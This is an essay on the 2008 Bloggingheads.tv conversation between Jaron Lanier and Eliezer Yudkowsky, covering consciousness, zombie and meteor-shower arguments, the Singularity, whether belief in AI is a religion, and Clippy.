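# The 2008 Bloggingheads.tv dialogue between Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI and the Singularity

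## The speakers, the recording and the ideas behind it

In autumn 2008 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded a video conversation of about 85 minutes for the website Bloggingheads.tv. It was advertised as a discussion of AI, covering whether people can build a thinking machine, when they might do it, and what it would mean for humanity. The two spent much of their time arguing instead about whether anyone can explain consciousness, and whether the people who expect thinking machines have founded something close to a religion. Lanier had been attacking AI as an idea since at least 2000. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a group whose members expected machines to overtake human intelligence and wanted the outcome to be safe.

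### The two men in 2008

Lanier made his name in virtual reality, computer-generated surroundings that a person sees through a headset and can act in. According to HuffPost's *Jaron Lanier*, a biography from around the time of the dialogue, he came up with the name "virtual reality", and VPL Research, a company he started in the early 1980s, was selling such products before anyone else. The biography reads as if he wrote it (one heading is "Celebrity fluff"), so these claims are probably his own.

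His posts in 2008 are easier to pin down. He was Scholar at Large at Microsoft, a title he held from 2006 to 2009 according to Edge's *Jaron Lanier*, and scholar-in-residence at the University of California, Berkeley. He also knew AI research from the inside. He had been chief scientist of Eyematic Interfaces, a firm that ended up as Google's visual pattern recognition unit. During the conversation, in a passage that a viewer later transcribed, he told Yudkowsky that he had built models of parts of the brain and worked on programs that recognise faces better than he can. (Lanier has prosopagnosia, a difficulty in recognising faces, so that is a lower bar than it sounds.)

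Yudkowsky's official title was Research Fellow at the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One viewer, Reetz (2009), called him the Institute's "head scientist" in *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off*. Yudkowsky's biography at Global Catastrophic Risks describes his main work as extending decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, to agents that can change their own source code. It also lists him as a founding director of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members favour using technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. In 2008 he was writing almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a blog about economics and errors of reasoning, and planned to turn the posts into a book. He later explained on his website that he had found he could write much faster that way.

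### Bloggingheads.tv and the date of the recording

The journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus started Bloggingheads.tv in November 2005. Shortly before his own appearance, Zimmer (2007) explained in *From blogger to blogginghead* that each speaker looked into the camera of his own computer and talked to the other by telephone. Viewers saw the two faces side by side. There was no moderator to point out when the speakers meant different things by a word. Yudkowsky felt afterwards that he had interviewed Lanier more than debated him.

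The exact day of recording is uncertain. The conversation was online by Sunday 2 November 2008, when an American blogger linked to it in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008). The link includes an end time of 84:43, which shows the conversation's length. Early commenters described the 4 November presidential election as upcoming.

Yudkowsky had already appeared on the site that year, in a dialogue with the science journalist John Horgan that went badly. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a written interview from 2016, Horgan blamed his own mistaken assumption that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who forecasts the arrival of superhuman machines from the growth of computing power. Horgan had also compared such forecasts to apocalyptic religion. A viewer warned Yudkowsky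 at the time that he would hear the comparison again, and Lanier later made it too.

The confusion with Kurzweil was common. The blogger who linked to the Lanier conversation thought Yudkowsky might be "wildly optimistic" about dates, then filled the rest of the post with a column about Kurzweil's predictions for 2030 and 2045.

### Lanier's "cybernetic totalists"

Lanier had set out his objections eight years earlier in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay for the online forum Edge. It described a creed he thought common among his colleagues, which he named cybernetic totalism, the belief that computation is the best way to understand people, culture and nature. Sources differ on when the essay appeared: Edge's page is dated 11.10.00, while the reprint, Lanier's *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2001), gives September 2000. Wired ran it in December 2000, according to the Los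 Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*.

He broke the creed into six beliefs and answered each:

1. **Patterns of information give the best understanding of reality.** Lanier answers that engineers cannot even build computers that behave like the ideal ones in theory. He adds that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater, because what counts as a computer depends on the culture around it.
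2. **People are nothing more than such patterns.** His main objection is practical: he thinks people who believe this write, and put up with, bad software. He also turns round the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person. The machine may have become cleverer, Lanier says, but the judge may equally have become stupider.
3. **Experience does not exist, or does not matter.** Lanier replies that an illusion is itself something a person experiences, so experience is the one thing nobody can dismiss as an illusion.
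4. **Something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture.** Evolution produced feet, fins and claws but never a wheel, and people did invent the wheel. Perhaps reasoning does something that evolution cannot.
5. **Faster hardware will bring better software.** Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for the same money, applies to hardware. Lanier's example is a program that indexed the files on his laptop in an hour; ten years later, on a far faster laptop, the job took all night.
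6. **Computers will soon overwhelm everything else and change life beyond recognition**, perhaps around 2020. Lanier too expected huge and sudden changes from technology. But he held that particular people would be responsible for them, and that calling machines autonomous was a way of dodging that responsibility.

Lanier asked readers to judge his reply to the sixth belief separately from the other five, which made sense because the replies rest on different kinds of claims. The replies to the second and fifth are partly claims about how software gets written, which experience can check. The reply to the third is philosophy. He also pictured a "circle of empathy" that each person draws around the beings who deserve respect and rights, and conceded that where to draw it is ultimately a matter of faith. He chose to leave computers outside his own circle.

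The essay was only half a manifesto because it lacked the other half, a description of the humane computer culture Lanier favoured. The essay was still in circulation when he talked to Yudkowsky. On 1 November 2008 Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008) quoted its attack on the cybernetic totalists in a news item about the power of computers over human finances.

### What Yudkowsky meant by the Singularity

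In its broadest use, the Singularity is a predicted point at which machines become more intelligent than people and change becomes too fast for humans to forecast. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people used the word for three different ideas. The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology help produce further advances, so progress speeds up along curves smooth enough to forecast. The Event Horizon school goes back to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who thought that humans could not foresee a future shaped by minds greater than their own. The Intelligence Explosion school takes its name from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that if intelligence produces technology that can improve intelligence, the process feeds back on itself.

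Yudkowsky belonged with Good. When Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on a conference the Institute had convened in San Francisco, he quoted Yudkowsky's illustration of the speeds involved: a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. (A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the sum is right.)

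In his 2016 interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky put the crux in a form that is easy to write down. Suppose an AI makes an improvement to itself of size *δ*, and this makes it clever enough to find a further improvement of size *kδ*. Repeat the step and the total gain is

*δ* + *kδ* + *k*²*δ* + …

If *k* stays below 1, the gains shrink and the total levels off at *δ*/(1 − *k*). If *k* is one half, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement, and there is no intelligence explosion. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, each gain is larger than the last and the AI far surpasses human ability. Nobody knows the value of *k*, but Yudkowsky argued that it depends on facts about algorithms, not on the personalities of people who believe in an intelligence explosion.

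Bailey reported that the Institute's chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. This goal differs from simply promoting AI because it rests on the assumption that such an AI could just as well be unfriendly.

Yudkowsky's published views also fit Lanier's description of the totalists poorly. In 2016 he rejected outright the fifth belief, that better hardware brings better software, telling Horgan that AI is a software problem and that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when it will arrive. Lanier had made nearly the same point against the totalists in 2000, when he wrote that somebody would have to write the program that starts the process and that he saw no evidence that people could. Both men thought software was the hard part, but Lanier took the difficulty as a reason for doubt, while Yudkowsky saw a research problem that would take an unknown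 amount of time to solve.

### Words they shared and used differently

Lanier opposed what he called "hard AI", the view that minds are a kind of computation and that people can therefore build them in machines. Philosophers more often call it "strong AI". It draws on reductionism, the view that everything that exists consists of simpler physical parts, which in principle explain it. A reductionist can believe that tables and toothaches exist, but denies that they need any ingredient besides their parts.

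Intelligence and consciousness also need to be distinguished. In this debate, intelligence means what a system can do, and superhuman AI would be a machine that outperforms people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Consciousness means having experiences, such as what it feels like to taste coffee. Philosophers sometimes imagine a "zombie", a being physically identical to a person but with no experience at all, to ask whether intelligence could exist without consciousness. Reetz's summary of the conversation shows how easily the two are confused. In it, the hard AI camp claims that science can understand intelligence and engineers can build it, while the humanists' objections are mainly about consciousness, so someone could accept both positions without contradiction.

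The word "humanism" caused the most confusion. For Lanier it meant treating people as different in kind from machines, and he recommended it to Yudkowsky as a better outlook for a scientist than what he called the hard AI religion. Yudkowsky answered that of course he considered himself a humanist, but he meant that he cared about human welfare and human values, not that people are made of anything special. According to a viewer's paraphrase, he later said he wanted AI to cure AIDS, solve ageing and, above all, not wipe out humanity. The contrast between the two men is less clear in Lanier's earlier writing. In 2000 he had tied humanism to the Enlightenment and to a belief in the goodness of rational understanding, which Yudkowsky could have endorsed without reservation.

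### What survives of the conversation

No full transcript seems to exist, so the video is the only complete record. Bloggingheads.tv hosted the original, and in March 2009 Reetz watched it through the website of the Future Salon, a discussion group that Lanier and Yudkowsky had both addressed. Wright announced in 2022 that Bloggingheads was ending, but the site stayed online afterward.

The best written source is a viewer's transcript of a few minutes of the conversation, starting at about 26:01, which covers the core of the argument about consciousness. It appears in *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, a 2021 essay that compares the conversation with a later quarrel between allies of the two men. The transcript contains errors. Lanier describes a mathematical "yield" of scalars where he must have said "field", and Yudkowsky denies saying "you do know" where the sense seems to call for "I do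 know". The second error matters more because the two were then arguing about who was claiming knowledge.

A 2008 comment gives the transcript some independent support. The commenter placed one of Lanier's retorts, "But that wasn't my statement", at around 29 minutes, and the same words appear near the end of the excerpt. The excerpt therefore comes from the right part of the recording, and it probably runs for three or four minutes, less than a twentieth of the whole.

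Viewers' comments from 2008 cover more but are less exact, even when they quote the speakers. One has Yudkowsky protesting plaintively "But I'm a humanist!", where the transcript has the calmer "of course I consider myself a humanist". Although the comments are good evidence that a subject came up, they are unreliable for either man's exact words.

### The running order and the opening disagreement

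For the shape of the whole conversation there is a list of topics in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence*. It looks like the site's own list, since Bloggingheads divided its videos into short headed segments. The order is:

- whether people are machines, and whether machines can be people
- the point of trying to explain consciousness
- whether there is anything but quarks, which are among the smallest known constituents of matter
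- Lanier's attack on the modern IQ test
- Yudkowsky's defence of the "ideology" of AI research
- Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered unwanted help to users of Microsoft Office, as a pure expression of AI culture

Half the headings are about minds and matter in general. None is about when AI might arrive, although the blurb promised that subject.

The list also leaves out the first disagreement on record. About two minutes in, Yudkowsky made a remark that one viewer took as doubt that the human brain had evolved. Another viewer corrected this, explaining that the question was how the evolved brain works, and in particular whether a person thinks by a kind of evolution, generating many random ideas and keeping the few that survive. Programmers use the same method in genetic algorithms. According to this viewer, Yudkowsky said that the brain does something else. Lanier apparently traced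 the theory to a saying of the chemist Linus Pauling, who recommended having many ideas and discarding the poor ones.

It is unclear from the comments whether Lanier was defending the theory or only explaining where it came from. In 2000 he had doubted it, asking whether theories in which random subconscious ideas compete until the best one wins fit what people actually do. If he still had those doubts in 2008, the two men began by arguing over a point on which they more or less agreed. Lanier treated Yudkowsky as a spokesman for hard AI, but on this point Yudkowsky disagreed with the fourth belief on Lanier's list.

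## Can consciousness be explained?

By the 26th minute, where the excerpt in *It's like poetry, they rhyme* begins, Lanier and Yudkowsky had moved from how brains think to whether science can study experience. Lanier described an endless, continuous field of numbers with one extra point off by itself. The field represented everything people can investigate by observation. The extra point represented what he called the "epistemological channel of experience", a way of knowing that he thought was hard to classify, hard to talk about and closed to empirical study.

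### The "super Dennett" question

Yudkowsky interrupted to ask Lanier whether he would have lost or gained something if a "super Dennett" turned up tomorrow and explained consciousness, so that Lanier knew how it worked.

Daniel Dennett, the Tufts University philosopher who wrote *Consciousness Explained* (1991), argued that once scientists have accounted for everything the brain does, including everything people believe and say about their inner lives, they will have nothing left to explain. Lanier thought the book failed to address consciousness at all, so he was unlikely to accept an explanation from Dennett. But Yudkowsky also offered a "super Lanier" in Dennett's place. He was asking whether Lanier would welcome an explanation if somebody had one, and that question does not depend on Dennett's theory being right.

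Lanier called the whole construction "completely absurd". Yudkowsky asked whether Lanier was ignorant of how consciousness works or was making a different kind of claim. Lanier gave both answers within a few seconds. "I don't think consciousness works," he said, meaning that it is not a machine and has no workings. Then he said that, to be precise, he did not know what it is. He said he knew how many other things work, including parts of the brain such as the olfactory bulb, which handles smell, but he thought consciousness was a different question.

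Yudkowsky responded to Lanier's admission of ignorance but not to his other answer. He asked why, if Lanier did not know how consciousness works, he was confident that nobody could explain it to him. Yudkowsky argued that such confidence would itself be rather deep knowledge about consciousness.

After each man briefly told the other that he sounded religious, Lanier denied having said that his own ignorance meant nobody could explain consciousness. A viewer replied that he was on record saying it. The transcript only partly supports the viewer. Lanier never explicitly said that nobody could explain consciousness, but he did say that experience can't be studied empirically and that the idea of someone explaining it is absurd, which leaves very little room for an explanation. He did not say that he reached this view because he was ignorant, and his next few sentences gave a different reason.

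### Lanier's argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the reason looks like this:

1. Science explains phenomena, the things that people experience.
2. Consciousness is the possibility of experience, and not one of the things experienced.
3. Consciousness is the only thing that would be no less real if it were an illusion.
4. So the methods that explain phenomena do not apply to consciousness.

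The premise about science is too narrow. Nobody has experienced a quark or the centre of the Earth; scientists infer both from things they do experience. Lanier could widen the premise to cover whatever people can infer from experience. But then it may also cover consciousness, because people routinely infer that others are conscious, and anaesthetists do so as part of their job.

The premise about illusion, which Lanier had already used against the cybernetic totalists in 2000, is the most secure of the three. Dennett's allies would answer that the illusion lies in what people believe about experience, such as that it has private qualities no description could capture, and that a brain can hold a false belief without any inner show. Even if Lanier is right, he has established only that experience exists, not what it is. A man with a headache can be wrong about its cause even though he cannot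 be wrong about being in pain.

Lanier also slips between two senses of "reduced". When he said that consciousness is the only thing that "isn't reduced if it were an illusion", the word meant made less, but his conclusion is about reduction in the sense of explaining a thing by its parts. Lightning remained just as real after physicists explained it as an electrical discharge. Yudkowsky's question about losing or gaining something was aimed at this confusion, whether or not he had noticed the word.

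Most of the argument depends on the remaining premise, that consciousness is not one of the things experienced. Lanier's 1995 essay *You Can't Argue with a Zombie* makes this premise easier to understand. In it, he imagined a device that would let him set off any pattern of firing in his own neurons, and he expected to find "a complete correlation" between the state of his brain and the content of his experience. So he expected scientists to explain why coffee smells different from petrol, and why he has the thoughts he has. But he held that they might have a perfect theory of what people experience and still have no theory of experience itself.

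He supported this with reports from friends who had taken psychedelic drugs. They told him that everything in their experience changed, but experience itself continued. He concluded that experience, as he understood the word, is "without state". If he is right, an experimenter has nothing to measure, because experience itself never varies.

But experience does seem to vary in at least one way, because people apparently have none under a general anaesthetic, and perhaps in dreamless sleep, and later have it again. If "the possibility of experience" means the capacity that a patient loses under anaesthetic and later regains, then it is a phenomenon like any other, and doctors already study it. Lanier needs a more abstract meaning, something like the condition for there being any phenomena at all. One viewer compared him on this point to Immanuel Kant, who asked what has to be true for anyone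 to experience anything.

Even on the abstract meaning, the conclusion does not follow without a further premise. The universe is in a class by itself, and cosmologists can still study it. Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, have also offered an account of why experience would seem to be in a separate class even if it were not. According to Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, people think about their own experiences with special concepts, and having these concepts can explain the facts that seem to require something non-physical. On this view, people mistake a gap between two ways of thinking about the brain for a gap between the brain and something else. Chalmers, the philosopher whose work on zombies is discussed below, has argued that the strategy must fail, and Carruthers and Veillet wrote their paper partly to answer him.

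### North Dakota and the prime numbers

Yudkowsky's objection works if Lanier was arguing that nobody will ever explain consciousness because Lanier himself doesn't know what it is, which would be a bad argument on any subject. But if Lanier was saying that the question contains a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing consciousness is, the objection fails, because a person can know that a question is confused without knowing much about its subject.

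The commenter Yvain, a pseudonym of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, put this better than Lanier had. Mathematicians have good evidence, he wrote, that every number is the sum of three primes, so someone who fails to find three primes that add up to 20145 should blame themselves and assume that the primes exist. North Dakota is not the sum of three primes either, but that is because it is not a number. Anyone can see this without knowing mathematics, and no evidence about numbers bears on it. Similarly, scientists' long record of explaining puzzling objects is a reason to expect an explanation of ball lightning, but it is no reason to expect one of consciousness if consciousness is not an object but the subject that does the perceiving.

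Yvain stated the mathematics loosely. Numbers up to 5 are not sums of three primes, so the claim should begin at 6. The corrected claim is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. (If three primes add up to an even number, one of them has to be 2, and the other two add up to the rest.) The Peruvian mathematician Harald Helfgott proved the half of Yvain's claim about odd numbers in 2013. The half about even numbers is still open, and Karazoupis treats it as a conjecture in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (posted 4 December 2026). Yvain's own example is odd and not very difficult, since 20145 = 5 + 11 + 20129. None of this affects the analogy, which only needs a number whose primes are hard to find.

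The analogy has a weakness, because everybody agrees that North Dakota is not a number, but Lanier and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether consciousness is the kind of thing science explains. Lanier therefore cannot treat his answer as obvious. Yvain claimed only that the argument was coherent, and was not sure that he agreed with it.

Judging by his earlier writing, Lanier was making the argument about categories. In a footnote to the 1995 essay, he accepted the label of dualist and defined his dualism by "two different epistemological channels, the empirical and the subjective". The lone point he described to Yudkowsky thirteen years later is the same idea. It would also explain why he refused to answer the "super Dennett" question, since someone who thinks that consciousness has no workings would consider it a category mistake to imagine learning them. Still, Lanier had just told Yudkowsky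 that he did not know what consciousness is, so Yudkowsky understandably heard an argument from ignorance.

In *Zombie Responses*, a post from April 2008, Yudkowsky had also written that the answer to "What is consciousness?" might partly consist of insights that make people realise they had been asking it the wrong way. Both men suspected that something was wrong with the question, but Lanier expected no explanation, while Yudkowsky expected that finding out what was wrong would be the explanation.

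### The listener who talks

Yudkowsky could also have replied with an argument from *Zombies! Zombies?*, an essay he had published seven months earlier and directed at the philosopher David Chalmers. The argument does not come up in the transcribed minutes.

Chalmers made the best-known use of the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that is physically identical to a person but has no experience. The duplicate has to match a person atom for atom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a zombie that only behaved like a person would not trouble physicalists, because many of them accept that behaviour is not enough for experience. If an exact physical duplicate without experience is possible, then all the physical facts together do not guarantee experience, and experience must be something extra. According to a summary of the dispute that Alexander passes on in *P-Zombies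 Would Report Qualia*, Chalmers and Yudkowsky agree that people have qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. They disagree about whether someone who knew the position of every particle would still need to be told that people have qualia.

Chalmers also thought that experience has no effect on the physical world, a view called epiphenomenalism. Yudkowsky granted that this is easy to imagine at first, but argued that it doesn't explain how people can report their own awareness. In his example, a zombie opens the refrigerator, finds no orange juice, and the words "Darn, I'm out of orange juice" form in its brain as they would in anybody's, with nobody inside to hear them. But a person who closes their eyes, notices that they are aware, and says aloud "I am aware" has caught this inner listener "in the act of listening". If the listener had no effects, he reasoned,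 it could not have caused the person to say so.

The next day Richard Chappell, a philosopher and blogger, objected that Yudkowsky had shown the zombie world to be strange but had found no contradiction in it. Yudkowsky replied with an argument in numbered steps, roughly as follows. The zombie world contains, by definition, every cause of anything observable, including the cause of his saying "I think therefore I am." His awareness certainly seems to cause him to say such things. The word "consciousness", if it means anything, refers to whatever that awareness is or whatever makes him report it. So the zombie world contains consciousness, which contradicts its definition. Yudkowsky did not present this as a proof, but he thought it highly probable that awareness causes such statements and that zombies are therefore impossible.

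Chalmers had seen the difficulty himself. He wrote that his zombie twin spends absurd amounts of time at a computer producing chapters about consciousness, and that whatever explains the twin's typing also explains his own. He called this "at once delightful and disturbing" but kept his view. He argued that simply having the experiences, which his twin lacks, justifies his belief that he is conscious.

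Lanier never argued from the possibility of zombies, so the parts of the essay about what people can and cannot imagine do not affect him. Frankish's *The Anti-Zombie Argument* showed in any case that a parallel argument from what people can conceive supports physicalism. But Lanier did talk about consciousness on camera for several minutes, and something caused him to do so. In 1995 he had agreed that physics alone could account for everything a brain does, and he predicted that neuroscientists would find "some little gizmo" in his head that produced his thoughts about having experiences. So he had already accepted Yudkowsky's main point, that whatever causes people to talk about consciousness can be studied.

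Lanier could still say that the gizmo explains his thoughts about experience but not experience itself. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point by distinguishing access to information from felt experience, a distinction Braddock summarises in *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*. Many arguments that experience has effects show only that access does, and Yudkowsky's awareness of his own awareness might be access of this kind. His reply therefore does not refute the premise that consciousness is not a phenomenon. He avoids the premise only by defining consciousness as whatever causes people to talk about it, a definition Lanier would reject.

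But if the gizmo alone explains what Lanier says, he would have told Yudkowsky about the lone point in the same words and with the same conviction even if he had never experienced anything. Lanier could avoid this conclusion by accepting that experience can affect matter, but he had ruled that out in 1995, when he recommended "a clean kind of dualism" that never mystifies the empirical world.

Taken literally, Lanier's joke about zombies supports Yudkowsky's position. In the 1995 essay, Lanier calls philosophers zombies if they deny that experience is a problem, and he claims he can recognise them from their writing ("Dennett is obviously a zombie"). Chalmers's zombies, by contrast, are undetectable because they write the same books as everyone else. If a lack of experience changed what philosophers publish, experience would have physical effects, and researchers could look for them, as Yudkowsky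 argued.

### A mind in a meteor shower

Not all of Yudkowsky's critics believed in something beyond physics. In *The poverty of reductionism* (2008), a blogger who thought the zombie argument "inane" argued that an algorithm for finding prime numbers is the same on an Intel chip and on a suitable arrangement of Tinkertoys, although the two have nothing physical in common. The blogger therefore asked in what sense anyone had reduced the algorithm to physics.

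Lanier's 1995 essay contains a thought experiment that pushes this doubt much further. Nothing written down from the 2008 conversation shows that he brought it up there. He had tried it on a class at Dartmouth College, and it begins with a story that believers in hard AI usually accept:

1. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. You notice no difference.
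2. They replace the silicon parts with software. If the job is all that matters, you still notice no difference. You are now a program, which is a long string of numbers.
3. Somebody measures the paths of the meteors in a meteor shower. The result is also a long string of numbers.
4. A string of numbers does one thing on one computer and something else on another. So search through all possible computers until you find one on which the meteor numbers run as a program equivalent to your brain.

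Lanier asked whether the meteor shower is now conscious. His students could object that the shower is soon over, and he told them to collect more data. They could also object that the computer really does the work. In response, he proposed a harder search, this time for a computer named Ralph that, when it reads the meteor data, runs all the brains and a copy of itself named Fred. Ralph and Fred are then equally good candidates for the real computer, and switching Ralph off makes no difference to the meteors.

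A second version, in *Mindless Thought Experiments*, starts with raindrops and moves on to a swarm of asteroids, because asteroids pull on one another by gravity and so can't be dismissed as passive. Lanier noticed that AI supporters usually objected at some point, but at different steps, and that a few accepted that there are conscious minds everywhere. He took this spread of responses as his result and did not claim to know where consciousness is.

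The search can succeed because anyone can write a table that translates a sequence of distinct states into the states of your brain's program. If the meteor shower passes through states *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *mₙ*, no two of them the same, and the program passes through *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *bₙ*, the table translates *m*₁ into *b*₁, *m*₂ into *b*₂ and so on. The meteors contribute only a sequence of distinct states. Lanier saw that such a table "feels like cheating", so he required a search for a computer with no knowledge of your brain built in. But somebody has to compare each candidate with your brain to know when to stop, so the knowledge that was in the table is now in the choice of computer. Picking one computer out of 2*ᵏ* takes *k* bits of information.

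The standard reply is that a real computation must also behave correctly for inputs it did not receive. A brain's program is a rule that gives the next state for every combination of present state and input:

*b*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*b*ₜ, *x*ₜ) for every possible input *x*ₜ

Suppose somebody asks you ten yes-or-no questions, choosing each one based on your earlier answers. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, and your brain's program has to cover all of them. The meteor shower happened once, so the table covers only one. A commenter on *Zombies Redacted*, Yudkowsky's 2016 abridgement of his zombie essay, similarly argued that a recording can reproduce what a person did on one occasion, but not what the person would have done "across all possible cases".

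Lanier had heard a similar argument from people who told him that a real computer does not have to know in advance what it will do. He answered in a footnote that they were crediting machines with "a mystical kind of free will". This is a poor answer, because a thermostat has no free will, yet it would have switched the heating on if the room had been colder. Saying what a machine would have done in other circumstances describes how it is built.

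He had a better answer elsewhere in the essay, though he used it for a slightly different purpose. Suppose a computer runs your brain's program and saves a complete record of everything that happens to you. Running the program again would compute nothing new, so why should it produce experience if copying the record does not? The standard reply has to be that the program could have responded to other inputs and the record could not. But those inputs never arrive, and it is strange that whether you are in pain now should depend on how you would have answered a question nobody asked. Supporters of hard AI can accept the strangeness, but they need to explain it.

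Even if the thought experiment succeeds, it counts against the idea that minds are computations, not against the idea that scientists can explain consciousness. Someone who thinks experience depends on the chemistry of living neurons could accept every step.

Lanier still drew a positive theory from it. He argued that if the universe can be divided in endless equally valid ways, into brains and chairs or into things no human would recognise, something must determine which division a person experiences. He compared consciousness to a radio dial that selects the division. The dial has no mechanism, which fits his later remark to Yudkowsky that consciousness has no workings. He expected people to ask whether each person has a dial or the universe has just one, and said the question makes no sense because dials do not exist in physical space.

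## Is belief in AI a religion, and is superhuman AI a danger?

When Yudkowsky asked how Lanier could be so sure that nobody could explain consciousness to him, Lanier laughed and said he had been having this conversation for decades. He said it was like talking to "a fundamentalist Christian or Muslim", because he admitted he didn't know while Yudkowsky claimed to know. Yudkowsky replied, according to the transcript in *It's like poetry, they rhyme*, that "I don't know but I'm willing to find out" is science, while "I don't know and you're not allowed to explain it to me" is religion.

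Lanier was complaining about too much certainty and Yudkowsky about a refusal to inquire. In this part of the dialogue, Yudkowsky had mostly asked questions and claimed very little. To support his charge, Lanier needed examples of believers in hard AI claiming to know things they didn't.

### What "religion" could mean

Calling a belief religious could mean that it is false, that it goes beyond the evidence, or that people hold it because they want to escape death.

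Yudkowsky seems to have thought Lanier was accusing him of holding false beliefs. One viewer noticed that he kept trying to find out which of his beliefs was supposed to be wrong, and that Lanier never named one. Lanier would have had trouble refuting the basic claim that intelligent machines are possible. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* jokes that people already build machines with human-level intelligence by having children and sending them to school. The joke assumes that a person is a machine, which Lanier denied. But in 1995 he had accepted that physics could account for everything a brain does, which is enough to support the joke's point about intelligence, as opposed to consciousness.

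The same viewer thought Lanier meant that the believers were claiming more than their evidence supported. When people have few facts to reason from, their reasoning starts to resemble theology. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says that machines will overtake humanity in 2045. It works less well against the claim that superhuman AI might be dangerous, because a claim about what might happen doesn't need much evidence, and confidently dismissing it would also go beyond the evidence.

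The most personal version of the charge is that believers in AI want to escape death, and it has some merit. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviewed a book by the science writer Adam Becker that opens with Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, including "perfect health, immortality". In his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, Lanier wrote that a materialist movement soon acquires its own eschatology, or doctrine about the end of the world, and he compared the technologists to early Marxists and Freudians. But a motive doesn't make a belief false, and people who badly wanted a smallpox vaccine got one. A wish to live forever is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but we would expect someone with that wish to reach optimistic conclusions, and Yudkowsky thought AI could easily kill everyone.

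Lanier answered this in a later conversation on Edge, where he described people who welcome a machine takeover and people who dread it as part of the same mythology. Religions do have hells as well as heavens. But if hoping for a takeover and fearing one both count as signs of religious belief, the only way to avoid being called religious is to agree with Lanier that there will be no takeover.

Lanier offered humanism as the cure because he thought it made people better scientists. One could test this by comparing the work of scientists with the two outlooks, but in the transcribed minutes Lanier's only example was himself. In 2010 he named some humanists in computing, including Alan Kay and Douglas Engelbart, whose 1968 demonstration anticipated much of the modern personal computer. Their work is good evidence that humanists build good tools, but they did not set out to explain the brain.

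Lanier's humanism, as a set of values, is hard to tell apart from Yudkowsky's. Lanier ended his *New Yorker* essay *There Is No A.I.* (2023) by arguing that technology can serve people only if "we decide that people enjoy a special status". That decision requires no theory about what people are made of. Yudkowsky had more or less made it already, since he wanted AI to cure diseases and leave humanity alive.

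### Useful beliefs and true ones

The two men also disagreed about what counts as a reason to believe something. According to one viewer, Lanier's central argument was that rejecting strong AI is better in practice, because people who believed in it wrote bad software and would probably continue to. The viewer disliked this argument and may have paraphrased it unkindly, but Lanier has since made an argument of the same form in print. In 2023 he wrote that "the most pragmatic position" is to think of AI as a tool, not a creature, and advised his colleagues to assume that AI does not exist because they would do better work that way.

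According to another viewer, Yudkowsky asked early in the conversation for a belief that Lanier held even though it was untrue. Hardly anyone can sincerely give an example, because to believe something is to think it true. A third viewer heard Lanier accept, between 19:30 and 20:48, that he had an unjustified belief and then deny that this was the point. Lanier could have admitted to an unjustified belief without contradiction, because such a belief may still be true. He could also have said that he was choosing a working assumption, just as a defence lawyer may assume that a client is innocent without having an opinion on the matter.

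Such an assumption can be a good guide to designing a program or teaching students. It can't show whether AI is possible, as Bayes' rule makes clear. Let *H* be the claim that machines can be intelligent and *E* the observation that people who believe *H* write bad software. Then

*P*(*H*|*E*) / *P*(¬*H*|*E*) = [*P*(*E*|*H*) / *P*(*E*|¬*H*)] × *P*(*H*) / *P*(¬*H*)

If believing *H* makes programmers careless about their users, it presumably does so whether or not *H* is true. If the chance of bad software is, for example, 70% either way, the fraction in square brackets is 1 and the odds don't change.

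Lanier could make a stronger argument that the software may be bad because its programmers have a false theory of people. *E* would then be more likely if *H* were false, so bad software would be evidence against *H*. But he would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as deadlines.

One commenter criticized Yudkowsky too, arguing that since nobody has a finished theory of truth, he must believe in objective truth because he finds the belief useful. But choosing a method because it is useful is different from judging its results by their usefulness. For example, people buy thermometers because they are useful, but they accept the reading even when they don't like it.

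### Clippy and the IQ test

Lanier's best-known example of bad software was Clippy, the Microsoft Office paperclip that popped up when it detected what looked like the start of a letter. To Lanier, it represented programs that guess what users want and leave them to adapt to the guess. He was doing paid work for Microsoft at the time.

The site's list of topics calls Clippy a "pure expression of AI culture", but it is a strange example. *The Lumière Project* (1998), by Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research, describes the work behind it. Their system estimated the probability that a user needed help and weighed it against how disruptive an interruption would be. The Office team used a simpler set of rules to decide when the character should appear. Clippy's unwanted interruptions were therefore due as much to the product team's omissions as to the AI researchers' beliefs.

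By 2023 Lanier had come to see AI as a possible remedy for the same fault. He described the misery of watching somebody at a doctor's front desk struggle to do what the software requires, and suggested that AI "might spell the end of this torture". For instance, a website could rearrange itself for a colour-blind visitor. Such a program would also have to predict what its user wants, so Lanier presumably objected to Clippy because it predicted badly and was hard to overrule.

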